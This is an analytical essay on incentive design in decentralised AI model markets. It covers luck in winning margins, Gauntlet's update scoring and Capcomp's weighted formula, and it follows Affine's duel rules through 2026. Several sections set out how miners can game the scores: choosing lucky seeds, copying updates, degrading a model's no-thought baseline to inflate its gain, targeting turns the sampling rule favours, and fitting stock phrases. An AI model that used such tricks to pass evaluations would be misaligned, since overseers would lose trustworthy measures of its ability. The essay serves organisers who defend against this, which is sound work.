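Miners can also pick out lucky runs in private, because Ralph's official test trains each recipe on the miner's own machine with a fixed seed. A miner could make 100 harmless changes to the recipe, run them all and submit the one with the lowest loss. If each change shifts the result as much as a new seed does, the best of the 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, which is enough to beat the margin. Ralph's design requires proof from the hardware that a run happened as reported, but that proof doesn't show how many other runs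 the miner discarded. The extra model sizes and hidden tasks make this harder. Drawing the seed from a block produced after submission would stop a miner from choosing a lucky run in advance.

### How the payment rule changes what luck is worth

*Open Source AI Agents Competing To Help You Code*, a page for the market on SN62, advertised over $10,000 a day for the winner. When only the winner is paid, the last small gain on the test can be worth more than all the earlier ones. If two miners have almost equal agents, one receives over $10,000 a day and the other receives nothing, so the miner in second place has a strong incentive to tune the agent to quirks of the test. One advantage of winner-takes-all over sharing the prize is that miners earn nothing by filling the market with copies of a losing entry.

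An entry fee discourages miners from submitting copies of the leading model in the hope of winning by luck. Suppose first place pays $10,000 and lasts a day. A copy that is only as good as the leader earns an average of $228 per attempt if it must win by two standard errors, and about $14 if it must win by three. A $50 fee would therefore make such copies unprofitable at the larger margin but not at the smaller one. The fee would hardly affect a miner whose model is three standard errors better than the leader, because that miner can expect about $5,000 even at the larger margin. The fee has to rise with the prize and with how long winners usually stay in first place.

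SN1 charges a fee in some competitions and accepts four submissions a day from each registration key. A limit per key is weak by itself, because a miner with ten keys can submit 280 entries in a week. SN97 only ever allows one model per key, so each new attempt requires another registration. Both limits also reduce how often a miner can use the official score as feedback, though a miner who can run the test privately doesn't need the official score.

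Graded payment makes a narrow win less valuable. *Gradients* describes a scheme in which the best miner on each task gets three points, the bottom quarter lose one, and the rest get nothing. But the system combines results over one, three and seven days, so a lucky win on one task is only a small part of the total. It then passes each miner's standing, as a share of the best miner's, through an S-shaped curve. A miner at 80% of the best standing gets 95% of the best final score, a miner at 50% gets 59%, and a miner at 20% gets 13%.

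Near the top of this curve, a miner earns little more by raising its score another point, whether honestly or by fitting the test. The curve is steep in the middle, so weaker miners still have a strong reason to improve their scores. Graded payment also makes it profitable to enter the same model under several keys. *Gradients* credits only the earliest of any entries with nearly identical losses, but a miner could retrain a copy until its losses differ enough to be credited too.

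Delaying payment helps only if the market uses the time to test the entry again. A moving average like SN9's spreads out the pay for a lucky round but doesn't reduce it. If each new round counts for 10%, the lucky miner gets 10% of a round's pay at first, then 9%, then 8.1%, and eventually collects a full round's pay.

Requiring entries to pass a second test on new items before payment works better than raising the bar on a single test. Suppose the bar is two standard errors in both tests. Of 300 challengers that are only as good as the current leader, about 7 would pass the first test and 0.16 would pass both, on average. An entry that is truly three standard errors better would pass both 71% of the time. A single test with a bar of three standard errors would accept such an entry only 50% of the time, and would let through more of the equal challengers by luck. The second test also adds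 little work when few entries reach it.

None of these payment rules stops distribution overfitting. A model that has learned the quirks of the source will pass a second test from the same source, justify its entry fee and keep its place in a graded ranking. The rules can only change how much a miner earns from overfitting.

### Gauntlet's payment for shared training

In a shared training run, a market can pay many miners for improving one model instead of choosing a winner. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the system that SN3 used before Teutonic. In each round, miners compute updates to the current model and publish them within a short time window. A validator measures how much an update Δ lowers the loss on some data D:

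LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the model's current parameters and β for a small step size. If the loss on random training text falls from 3.000 to 2.990, the update scores 0.010.

These scores vary greatly from round to round, even for a miner who does nothing differently, but the ranking of miners within a round is fairly informative. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the few miners it tests together, and feeds the ranks into a rating system like those used for chess players. In a simulation, this rating soon distinguished between a miner who processed twice the usual data, an ordinary miner, and a miner whose model was three rounds out of date.

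Miners can copy each other here too, because they publish their updates where others can read them. Gauntlet gives each miner a different portion of data to train on in each round. The validator then compares the update's LossScore on that portion with its LossScore on random data. It records +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data, as an honest miner's usually should, and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. If an honest miner gets +1 80% of the time, the average approaches 0.6. A copier gets +1 about half the time, so its average ends up near zero.

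Gauntlet multiplies this average by the miner's rating, so a copier's score also falls to around zero. The validator also checks that updates arrive on time, have the right format and come from an up-to-date model. Each failed check cuts the running average by a quarter.

The comparison depends only on which score is higher, so a miner could probably pass by copying someone else's update and training it a little on the assigned data. The short publication window limits the time for this.

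Gauntlet sets each miner's pay by subtracting the lowest score from the miner's score and squaring the result. Lidin and colleagues want miners to combine their machines into one strong entry instead of registering many weak ones. If ten graphics processors together score ten times as high as one, the combined entry gets a weight of 100, while ten separate entries get 10 in total. But if the ten together score only three times as high, the combined entry gets 9 and splitting pays better. Squaring therefore rewards combining only if more computing raises the score fast enough.

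Lidin and colleagues report a run in which miners trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Validators tested five miners per round, and the system averaged the updates of the 15 miners with the highest scores. It scaled these updates to equal size so that no miner could dominate by sending a huge one. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the same as a conventionally trained model with the same number of steps. It scored half a point lower on PIQA, another common-sense test, and 0.3 points higher on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The miners may have used up to 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the conventional model, so these results don't show that paying miners made training more efficient.

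*Covenant-72B* (2026) used Gauntlet for a much larger model with about 20 participants at a time, each running eight processors, according to Clark. It applied a stricter rule to copying, giving a negative score to any miner whose update helped more on random data than on the assigned data.

Paying for updates removes much of the reason to hoard, because an update is made for the current model and loses value once other miners have changed it. A miner also doesn't have to beat an incumbent, so small contributions can earn something. The incentive to overfit takes another form, because Gauntlet pays for an immediate fall in loss on the training corpus. Miners therefore have no reason to make a change that would help only later or on other kinds of text. Lidin and colleagues saw the loss fall faster than in conventional training during the first half of the run, and suggest that miners were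 processing more data or tuning their settings for immediate gains. If those settings slow later progress, everyone who uses the shared model is worse off.

In April 2026 Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor known as Const, replaced the system with Teutonic. TAO Daily reports that Steeves, who says he wrote the original mechanism, told the community that it forced everyone to use the same hardware and left them little to optimise. Gauntlet did let miners choose their own training settings and process extra data, but they all had to work on the same model and follow the same schedule. Teutonic lets miners train however they like, but it brings back the winning margin and the incentive to hoard.

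## Check that the score pays for the ability wanted

A challenger can beat the incumbent by a wide margin without being better at the ability the market wants. Many markets calculate the score from several terms, such as accuracy, speed and cost, and publish the weight of each. Those weights are a poor guide to which terms decide the ranking, because a term affects the ranking only if entries differ on it.

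### How to calculate a term's influence

An organiser can estimate each term's influence from the results of a recent round:

1. List every entry's score on each term, on the scale that the formula uses.
2. Add up each term's weight across all the parts of the formula where it appears.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of each term among the entries.
4. Multiply the weight by the standard deviation.
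5. Divide each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose a score weights accuracy at 80% and speed at 20%, and the standard deviation among entries is 0.01 for accuracy and 0.10 for speed. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.008 for accuracy and 0.020 for speed. Speed then has 71% of the influence despite having a fifth of the weight, so a miner has good reason to work on speed.

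Compilers of public rankings have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six indices, including two university league tables, and found that a term's stated weight hardly ever matched its influence on the total score. They measured influence as the share of the total score's variance that would disappear, on average, if that term were held fixed.

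In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. The three are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications therefore account for 7/9, or 78%, of the variance in the total, and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but the shares of unrelated terms must add up to 100%.)

Putting all the terms on the same scale doesn't fully solve this. If the dean does so, but people who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7, then holding teaching fixed removes 66% of the variance. Holding publications fixed removes only 23%. The five steps above ignore such correlations. An organiser who wants to include them can calculate the "effective weight" of each term instead:

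cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / var(y)

Here wᵢ is the term's weight, xᵢ is an entry's score on it, and y is the total score. Effective weights add up to 100%, although a weight can be negative.

### What Capcomp's formula rewarded

Capcomp (SN103) pays miners for combining LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adjust a language model for some purpose. Capcomp publishes the fixed pool of 30 adapters and names the model they attach to, Qwen3-8B. A miner submits a recipe stating which adapters to merge, how to merge them, and how much to compress the result. The market builds the merged model and tests it on 1,350 hidden logic puzzles and programming problems, and on 100 tasks of other kinds.

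An anonymous audit of 2 September, *Capcomp pays for terseness, not capability* (2026), calculated each term's influence from the scores of 296 entries on Capcomp's public console. The auditor also runs tests of Capcomp entries, so may be a miner with an interest in the rules. Capcomp's list of adapters confirms the model and the pool but contains no scores. The auditor's formula does reproduce the published grade of one run's best entry from its parts:

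0.5 × 0.3077 + 0.4 × 0.0500 + 0.1 × 1.0000 = 0.2739

The three parts are quality, improvement over the unmodified model, and cost. This match supports the formula but not the scores that go into it, because the program that measures the entries isn't public. Some terms enter by more than one route, so their total weights look like this:

| Term | Through quality | Through improvement | Through cost | Total |
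|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.275 | 0.450 | – | 0.725 |
| Token efficiency | 0.050 | – | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Four smaller terms | 0.175 | – | – | 0.175 |

Token efficiency has a designed weight of 0.150 out of 1.050, or about 14%. But it varied about ten times as much among the entries as completion did, and the auditor attributed 56% of the actual spread in scores to it.

Another term, stage balance, had about 7% of the weight but accounted for less than 3% of the spread between entries. It is a geometric mean of scores on twelve kinds of task, and every entry scored zero on two of them. The formula replaces each zero with 0.001 so that the mean doesn't become zero, but the two impossible tasks still cut the term to less than half of what the other ten would give, and they shrink the differences between entries too.

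### Whether Capcomp paid for short answers

The audit's title goes further than its figures allow. Token efficiency isn't a pure measure of brevity, because Capcomp divides the tokens an entry writes by the number of tasks it completes. If c is the share of tasks completed and t is the average number of tokens per task attempted, then

token efficiency = min(1, 3000 × c/t).

An entry can therefore raise this term by writing less or by completing more.

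The median entry completed 13.9% of tasks and wrote 451 tokens per task. Cutting its output by 10% without losing any completions would raise its grade by 0.0110. *Capcomp pays for terseness, not capability* equates this with completing another 1.5% of all tasks, but that leaves out the effect of completion on token efficiency. One more percentage point of completion adds 0.017 to the grade, 0.007 directly and 0.010 through token efficiency. The 10% cut therefore raises the grade as much as about 0.6 points of completion would. It also brings the median entry to the ceiling on token efficiency, so further cuts would not raise its grade.

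The grade had a correlation of 0.82 with completion and −0.67 with answer length, while completion and length had a correlation of only −0.16 with each other. If all three figures cover the same entries, they imply effective weights of about 60% for completion and 37% for length. Capcomp rewarded capability more than brevity, but length still counted for well over twice the 14% that the design gave to the whole token term. A miner may find it easier to shorten answers by a tenth than to solve more problems.

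Short answers save money for a buyer who pays by the token. Nothing in the audit suggests that miners gave up correct answers to get shorter ones, and the entries with shorter answers completed slightly more tasks.

A term's spread can also understate its effect on a market. Capcomp gives credit for compressing the merged adapter, with a weight of only 0.025. Shrinking the adapter from 333 MB to 42 MB adds 0.0146 to the grade, and the miner knows this before any test. Of the 296 entries, 232 used the smaller size, including all of the top 30. Because most miners made the same choice, the term shows little spread, but it has probably shaped nearly every entry. An organiser should therefore also calculate how much each easy change to an entry would add to the grade.

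### Differences too small to measure

In one run, Capcomp's ten paid places spanned 0.00536 of grade, so the median entry's 10% cut would have raised its grade by twice the gap between tenth place and first. The auditor estimates that random task selection gives a single grade a standard error of 0.0072, again counting only the direct effect of completion. The standard error would be about 0.017 for an entry below the ceiling on token efficiency.

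These errors apply to a single entry's grade. Capcomp tests all its entries on the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them more precise. If two entries at the ceiling get different results on 54 of the 1,350 tasks, the difference between their grades has a standard error of about 0.0039. First place led second by 0.0020, about half that standard error, and received 90% of the pay while second place received 5%. The lead is worth fewer than four completed tasks.

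Capcomp uses a paired test only to compare each entry with the unmodified model. Applying the test to neighbouring entries in the ranking would show which are really tied, and the market could then pool their pay.

### Requiring a win on every task

A market can avoid weights by requiring the winner to be best at everything. Affine (SN120), a market for reasoning models, used this rule in 2025, before switching to duels between two models. Validators looked for a model that outperformed all the others in every environment, or type of task, and the winner took the whole reward. TAO Daily's *AFFINE (Subnet 120)* counts eight environments, including online shopping, text adventures and logic problems.

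Under the rule, a huge lead in one environment cannot make up for a loss in another, so unequal spread is no longer a problem and a miner can no longer win by training only for the easiest environment. Affine called the mechanism "overfitting-proof", but explained the term to mean only that a miner can't cheat by overfitting to a single environment. A miner could still fit the test distributions of all eight.

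TAO Daily took the exclusion of weak and duplicate entries as evidence that the safeguards worked. At the time, 70 of 173 submitted models had passed the filters. This pass rate shows that the filters were strict, but not how well the 70 models would do on other tasks.

The rule also rejects many better models. Suppose a challenger is truly better in all eight environments and has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it passes all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To raise that to 90%, it needs a 98.7% chance of passing each test, which takes about three times as many test items per environment. The rule rejects fewer better models when a model that does well in one test tends to do well in the others.

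Drug regulators face the same trade-off when a trial measures several outcomes, which the FDA covers in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, if a drug must succeed on both of two outcomes, the regulator needs no stricter standard for either, but the trial is more likely to miss a real benefit. If success on any one outcome is enough, the researchers need a plan to account for successes that occur by chance.

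Even when a model must win in all eight environments, each environment needs a winning margin large enough on its own to rule out luck. If any lead counts, a model exactly as good as the incumbent wins all eight independent tests only once in 256 attempts, but a model that is far ahead in seven environments and equal in the eighth wins half the time.

A less wasteful rule would require a clear lead on the average across all environments and no large loss in any one. Suppose the market allows a measured loss of up to two standard errors per environment. A model that is truly no worse in any environment would stay within that limit in all eight at least 83% of the time. The scores being averaged would need similar spreads, or environments with wider spreads would again have a hidden influence on the result.

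### Rescale the terms

Dividing each term by its standard deviation before applying the weights brings its influence closer to its intended weight. By the five-step calculation, token efficiency on Capcomp had about twice the influence of completion, although it had only a fifth of completion's weight. Rescaling would restore the intended ratio of one to five.

The organiser should fix each term's scale before the contest, using a varied set of trial entries. If the scale depends on the current entries, a miner could register a batch of terrible models to increase the spread of one term and reduce its influence. Rescaling also magnifies chance error in a term on which entries hardly differ. A task that everyone fails has no spread and cannot be rescaled, so the organiser should replace it.

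Strong correlations between terms can make the intended balance impossible. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give the components of five of the indices they studied the influence the makers had stated. In four cases, some weights had to be negative. In the fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but holding one fixed would have reduced the index's variance by 67%, while holding the other fixed would have reduced it by only 9%. They would have needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41, respectively, to achieve the intended balance.

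### Treat cost as a limit

If a buyer needs answers below a certain cost, the market can reject entries that exceed it and ignore cost among the rest. The limit should be based on what buyers can afford. Capcomp's entries below the token ceiling averaged 470 tokens per task, with a standard deviation of 69. A limit of 600 tokens per task would have admitted most of them without paying anyone to write less. Capcomp's budget of 3,000 tokens per completed task was close to what the typical entry used, so small cuts in length paid well.

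In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because staying short was so much easier than answering correctly. Only cutting the weight to a quarter of its original value made a clear difference.

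The researchers then tried two remedies. They rescaled each reward separately before adding them, instead of rescaling the sum, and they paid the length reward only when the answer was correct. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum rescaled | 50.2% | 2.1% |
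| Each reward rescaled | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Sum rescaled, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Each reward rescaled, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of both remedies beat the original model's accuracy. On MATH, an easier test, accuracy barely changed with any method. Liu and colleagues studied one model's training rather than competing miners, but a miner who trains a model on a market's scoring formula gives it much the same incentives.

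Another way to handle differences in compute is to give every entry the same budget. AlphaNeural documents a contest in which miners submit programs that generate training data. The organiser trains one model on the incumbent's data and another on the challenger's, using the same number of tokens for each. With a time limit instead, a miner could win by producing data that is quick to process rather than data that improves the model more.

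### Keep a strong baseline and try bad entries

The baseline should be the best result a buyer could get without the market. For Capcomp, that is the best single adapter, because merging several is pointless if one of them does better alone. Capcomp used to measure single adapters but stopped to save computing time. According to a comment in its code, which the auditor quotes, a merge that does worse than a single adapter can now win.

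The remaining baseline is the unmodified model, which completes 11.2% of tasks. Entries must beat it by two percentage points, and in the run described above all 39 measured entries did. The best completed 15.6%. If some single adapter completes 15%, most of the best entry's gain was available without merging. Capcomp's list marks the abilities of 18 of the 30 adapters as "unmeasured", so the list doesn't show how strong the best adapter is.

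The auditor says testing all 30 adapters would take about one day's run. The organiser should then retest the top-scoring adapter on new tasks, since luck alone could add about two percentage points to the best of 30 scores.

Before launch, the organiser should also submit entries that deserve to lose:

| Trial entry | Fault that a good score would reveal |
|---|---|
| Empty or one-word answers | The formula pays for low cost without useful work |
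| Nonsense in the correct format | Format counts for too much |
| The unmodified starting model | The entry bar is too low |
| The incumbent with some of its weights damaged | The test cannot detect a loss of ability |
| The incumbent with shorter but less accurate answers | Savings outweigh mistakes |

Capcomp's formula handles empty answers well, because an entry that completes nothing scores zero for token efficiency. If the formula counted tokens per attempt instead, that entry would get full marks for token efficiency. Submitting nonsense in the correct format is a more useful test of Capcomp, since the task on which entries scored highest checks only the format of an answer.

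The organiser should repeat these trials whenever the formula changes, and add the cheapest tricks that miners have found since the last one.

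## Follow one market through its changes: Affine in 2026

Affine, the market for reasoning models on SN120, changed its scoring formula, winning margin and pool of test items several times between early August and September 2026. It compared two models at a time, in what it calls a duel, and no longer required a winner to lead in every type of task, as it had in 2025. Affine publishes full records of these duels, and many miners publish their models, training data and tools, so we can follow how miners responded to each change.

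Miners have a stake in the rules they describe, but outsiders can check some of their accounts. The *Affine SN120 mining harness* on Hugging Face, a set of tools from 8 August for testing a model before submitting it, includes an unmodified copy of Affine's scoring program. The harness first rescores 95 published duels, and its author tells users to stop if any verdict differs from the published one.

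### How a duel works

The test items come from recorded sessions in which an AI agent works on a task, usually fixing software. At each turn of a session, the agent writes a short thought and then an action, such as a command for the computer to run. A duel uses about 1,300 turns. For each one:

1. The incumbent and the challenger read the same session up to that point, and each writes its own thought and action.
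2. A third model, the teacher, continues the session three times from the same point. In August the teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.
3. The evaluator measures how probable each of the teacher's three actions is when the teacher has read a contestant's thought, and how probable it is with no thought at all.
4. The increases in probability determine the contestant's score for the turn.

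For a teacher action yᵢ and a contestant's thought z, the gain is

aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | z) − log P(yᵢ | ∅)

Here P is the probability that the teacher gives to the action, and ∅ is an empty thought. A positive gain means that the thought made the teacher's action easier to predict. Version 4 of the score, which Affine used in late August, combines the gains like this:

score = τ × log((1/k) Σᵢ exp(aᵢ/τ))

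The number of teacher actions, k, is 3. The constant τ is 0.03, and a smaller value would let the largest gain dominate more. A model's final score is its average over all turns.

Version 3 used the gain itself, or the plain average of the gains if there were several teacher actions. The difference from version 4 matters when the teacher could sensibly do more than one thing, such as run the tests, open a file or search the code. A thought that points clearly to the tests might produce gains of 0.09, 0 and −0.03 for these actions, while a vaguer thought produces 0.03 for each. Version 3 would score the clear thought 0.02 and the vague one 0.03, while version 4 would score them 0.059 and 0.03.

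According to the FriendliAI listing for the model *uni a2af2bcf*, the contestant's own action doesn't count towards the score. A model could therefore earn points with a thought that suggests the right command and then run a different one. Affine has a "causality" check, apparently meant to ensure that the thought affects the action. To win, a model must pass this check on at least 30% of turns, and its median thought must be at least 80 characters long.

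Affine-I, one of the market's models, outscored Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on most of the benchmarks in TAO Daily's *Affine-I Just ‘Benched’ Qwen3-32B across Several Benchmarks*. But a duel measures something much narrower than those benchmarks.

### Four rules in under three weeks

The rule for winning changed along with the score:

| Period | Score for a turn | Lead that a challenger needed |
|---|---|---|
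| Before the changes of 5–6 August | the teacher's gain plus a share of the contestant's own gain | 0.05 |
| 8 August | the same | more than 0.02 and more than 3 SE |
| Version 3, later in August | the teacher's gain only | more than 0.002 and more than 2 SE |
| Version 4, in use by 17 August | the teacher's gain only, weighted towards the best match | the same |

The contestant's own gain measured how much a thought raised the contestant's probability of producing the teacher's action. A miner could increase it by making the model worse without a thought. Suppose a model gives the teacher's action a log-probability of −0.50 without a thought and −0.45 with one, a gain of 0.05. If the miner trains the model so that the first figure falls to −0.55 and the second stays the same, the gain doubles to 0.10.

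By 8 August Affine had a limit that seems meant to prevent this kind of scoring-rule gaming. It was called the baseline band and was set at 1.25 times the incumbent's figure. If the limit applies to the log-probability without a thought, the model in the example would still pass, because its figure is only 1.1 times the original. Version 3 solved the problem by dropping the contestant's own gain.

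Because the score had also changed, the smaller winning margin didn't make winning ten times easier. On 25 August the incumbent scored only about 0.018 under version 4, so a challenger would have had to more than double that score to lead by 0.02. The separate decision to require two standard errors instead of three made a challenger only as good as the incumbent about 17 times as likely to win by luck.

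Affine had accepted only four of 271 submissions by 8 August, but by 25 August it was on its 41st incumbent. The looser rule let in smaller real improvements and more entries that won by luck, and we can't tell from the count how many of each there were.

Some changes came at awkward moments for miners. On 5–6 August Affine lowered the minimum for a calibration ratio from 1.0 to 0.3, and two models that had failed under the old limit retroactively became incumbents. The switch from version 3 to version 4 came while the 34th incumbent was in place. On Hugging Face, the miner of the model R637 reports a home test against that incumbent under version 3, and Featherless (2026), a model-hosting company, lists a model whose miner tested it against the same incumbent under version 4. R637 passed its home test with a lead of 0.0057, above the required 0.0039, but that result was weak evidence of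 how it would do under the new formula.

Affine's records also lagged behind its rules. In late August they listed τ = 0.03, which belongs to version 4, but gave each turn's score as a plain average. In one duel, the incumbent scored 0.0097 by the plain average and 0.0177 under version 4. The difference is four times the minimum winning margin, so a miner who compared a model's version 4 score with the incumbent's published score could easily have mistaken a losing model for a winner.

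### A cheap rehearsal from published duels

The records contain the teacher's thought and action for every turn of a duel, and a miner can use them to work out the incumbent's score on each turn. Under the rules of 8 August, a miner could measure a new model's own gain on the same turns without running the teacher or the incumbent. This took two GPUs and cost $5 to $8, compared with eight GPUs and about $33 for a full rehearsal with all three models.

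The difference in own gain predicted 90% of the variation in final leads (R² = 0.90). The harness's author tested the method on 79 published duels, leaving each duel out of the calculation that predicted its result. A threshold of 0.020 would have rejected 92% of the challengers and kept both winners.

Some of this accuracy was automatic because the own gain was part of the score it predicted. Two winners are also too few to show how often the threshold would reject a good model. Screening could still save a miner a lot of money. Full rehearsals of 20 candidates would cost $660, while screening them all at $8 each and fully rehearsing the best two would cost $226.

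Affine allows each registration key only one submission ever, so miners have a strong reason to test their models before submitting. They also need to choose among versions of the same model, because longer training doesn't always help. One miner won with a version trained for 300 steps. The 1,000-step version led by only 1.96 standard errors, and the 1,500-step version never won.

A miner who picks the best of many candidates on old turns mildly overfits to those turns, but luck on them doesn't carry over to a duel on new ones. Repeated screening does more harm when the score is a poor measure, because the miner then keeps whichever candidate best exploits the score's flaws.

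Once Affine had removed the own gain from the score, rehearsals needed the teacher again, and some miners saved money by using very few turns. According to its Hugging Face page, R959 beat the incumbent on 79 turns. Its lead was 0.0064, with a standard error of 0.0026, about twice that of a full duel. The page also mentions two related versions that failed, R937 and R947. A miner who screens many versions will see a few pass by luck, but the full duel on fresh turns will reject nearly all of those.

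### Why the larger corpus only helped a little

On 6 August, Affine stopped miners from gaining by training on the turns used in duels, which had let them memorise test items. By 8 August, Affine was choosing the turns for each duel with a seed made from the miner's registration key and the hash of the block that reveals the submission. Miners therefore can't know during training which turns will be chosen.

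Miners can still prepare for the whole corpus, because both it and the teacher model are public. Affine made this more work by enlarging the corpus from 9,871 turns to 18,384 on 8 August, and to 189,158 by September. The harness trains on 4,000 turns by default. If every turn were equally likely to come up, those 4,000 would make up on average 22% of the turns in a duel with the August corpus, but only 2% with the September one.

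Miners can also collect the teacher's answers from old duels without running the teacher. *yibaiershi_cont*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains 63,857 of these answers, covering 23,478 turns from 1,712 software projects.

The teacher answers again in a live duel, so a stored answer may not match exactly, but the teacher's answers to the same turn are often very similar. For one turn in *data 10k dedup canon* on Hugging Face, all eight sampled answers inspect the same earlier code change, and five use the same command. A model that has learned the common answer has an advantage whenever that turn comes up, so some sample overfitting is still possible.

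That turn also shows a problem with the recorded sessions. Several of the teacher's thoughts describe finding the bug's fix in the project's history and opening it to see how it works. A contestant scores well here if its thought points towards looking up the answer, but a customer with an unsolved bug has no fix to look up. One example isn't enough to show how common this is, but an organiser could remove later changes from each project's history before recording the sessions.

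### How the sampling rule favours some turns

Affine sorts the turns into groups so that a project with thousands of turns doesn't take over the test. It then goes round the groups, taking one turn at a time until it has enough. *affine-lab* on Hugging Face, which holds training material for the September corpus, works out what this means for miners. There are 7,419 groups and a duel needs 1,300 turns, so 1,300 groups supply one turn each. The chance that a duel includes a particular turn is

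(1,300 / 7,419) / group size = 0.175 / group size

A turn that is alone in its group has a 17.5% chance of coming up in any duel. Each turn in a group of 25, about the average size, has a 0.7% chance.

The makers of *affine-lab* ranked the turns by this chance divided by the number of tokens that the teacher would need to generate. They also repeated likely turns more often in the training data. A hypothetical miner who can afford a million tokens shows why this pays:

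| | Turns from small groups | Turns from large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in each group | 2 | 50 |
| Chance that a duel includes a given turn | 8.8% | 0.35% |
| Tokens needed per turn | 400 | 200 |
| Turns the miner can prepare | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Prepared turns in an average duel | 219 | 18 |

Choosing small groups lets the miner prepare for 17% of the duel instead of about 1%, even though each turn costs twice as much. The corpus has 189,158 turns, but a miner who knows the sampling rule doesn't need to cover most of them.

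The rule can also give one project far too much weight. In an earlier corpus, Conan, a software package manager, supplied 2.8% of the turns but 279 of the 1,140 groups, or 24%, because the grouping program had put each Conan code change in a separate group. Duels drew from Conan about 25 times as often as from other projects of the same size, according to *data 10k dedup canon*.

This gives miners a reason to fit their models to Conan, which would be distribution overfitting, but they responded in different ways. One training set collected from duels was 65% Conan. *data 10k dedup canon* cut that share to 16% for better balance, but Pygments, another project, then made up 45%. *yibaiershi_cont* kept the duels' uneven mixture because it reflects what models face in the test. These datasets don't show whether the resulting models did worse on other projects.

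An organiser can fix both problems by first setting each project's share according to what customers need, then merging small groups within each project. If every group had at least 25 turns and a duel still drew one turn each from 1,300 of 7,419 groups, no turn would have more than a 0.7% chance of being drawn.

### Three challengers that picked the right command and lost

On 25 August an experimenter posted *AFF_results*, a set of simulated duels, on Hugging Face. The duels compared three challengers of about 35 billion parameters with the 41st incumbent on 1,290 turns from a published duel. The experimenter used Affine's scoring code and took the incumbent's answers from the record, so all the models were tested on the same turns and teacher actions. A few turns were excluded because a challenger produced no usable action.

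| | Score | Lead over the incumbent | SE | Turns won | Right command | Exact action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test7 | 0.0153 | −0.0025 | 0.0012 | 56% | 89% | 30% |
| test4 | 0.0150 | −0.0027 | 0.0012 | 56% | 87% | 32% |
| qlora | 0.0146 | −0.0032 | 0.0011 | 57% | 87% | 33% |
| Incumbent | 0.0177 | – | – | – | 79% | 38% |

"Right command" means that the contestant chose the same program as the teacher, such as the search tool grep. "Exact action" means that everything else matched too, including the file names and options. All three challengers chose the right program more often than the incumbent and won most of the turns. They still lost overall because they lost turns by larger margins than they won them.

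The experimenter attributes the result to version 4 rewarding a close match with at least one teacher action. On turns where test4 matched an action exactly, it led the incumbent by 0.0086 on average, but it trailed by 0.0081 on the rest. Since it matched on only 32% of turns, it trailed overall by 0.68 × 0.0081 − 0.32 × 0.0086, or about 0.0027.

This arithmetic describes the loss but doesn't fully explain it. The score depends on the thought, and an exact action is only a sign that the thought pointed the right way. Any model will also tend to look good on turns where it happened to match the teacher.

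The result is consistent with distribution overfitting, since the incumbent may have learned more of the teacher's habits, such as how many lines of a file to display. But nobody checked which model fixed more bugs, so the result doesn't establish overfitting. The experimenter warns against reading the loss as a lack of coding ability.

By September Affine had replaced its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, with Qwen3.8-27B. Affine could use the new teacher to rescore its August incumbents and the models they had beaten. If the incumbents kept their lead, they probably learned more than GLM-4.5-Air's tendencies. If the ranking changed greatly, much of their lead was specific to the old teacher.

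The simulation also shows that short rehearsals can mislead. Over the first 300 turns, qlora scored only 0.4 standard errors below the incumbent and looked nearly as good. Over the full set, it scored 2.8 standard errors below and was the worst of the three. Training on published teacher answers could also have inflated the challengers' scores, because the simulation reused published answers, while a live duel would use new ones.

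### What a stock closing phrase was worth

Both the incumbent and the challengers ended almost every thought with a fixed phrase that contained no information about the particular bug. The incumbent's phrase included the words "the usual choice is to check first" and ended by announcing the next command. The challengers' phrase was a request for "the next bash command only, with no explanation".

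To see whether the incumbent won because of its phrase, the experimenter took 300 turns from the simulated duels, removed each model's phrase and added one of the two phrases in its place. The teacher then scored the same thoughts with each ending:

| Model | Gain from the incumbent's phrase over the challengers' | SE |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | +0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| test4 | −0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| test7 | +0.0014 | 0.0010 |
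| qlora | +0.0024 | 0.0011 |

The incumbent did equally well with either phrase, so the phrase doesn't explain its lead. There is only weak evidence for the experimenter's other conclusion, that the challengers' phrase was holding test7 and qlora back. Only qlora's difference exceeds two standard errors, and with four independent comparisons there is about a 10% chance that at least one would be that large by luck.

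A second experiment came closer to measuring the value of having a phrase at all, which swapping one phrase for another doesn't show. It treated the teacher as a challenger and scored the teacher's own thoughts on the same 300 turns.

This needed some care, because each teacher action in the record came from one of the teacher's thoughts. A thought is naturally very good at predicting the action that it led to. With those pairs included, the teacher scored 0.0332 and seemed to beat everyone easily. Without them, it came last:

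| Thoughts | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.0055 |
| Teacher's own, with the challengers' closing phrase | 0.0128 |
| Teacher's own, with the incumbent's closing phrase | 0.0139 |
| Incumbent's | 0.0135 |
| test7's | 0.0147 |

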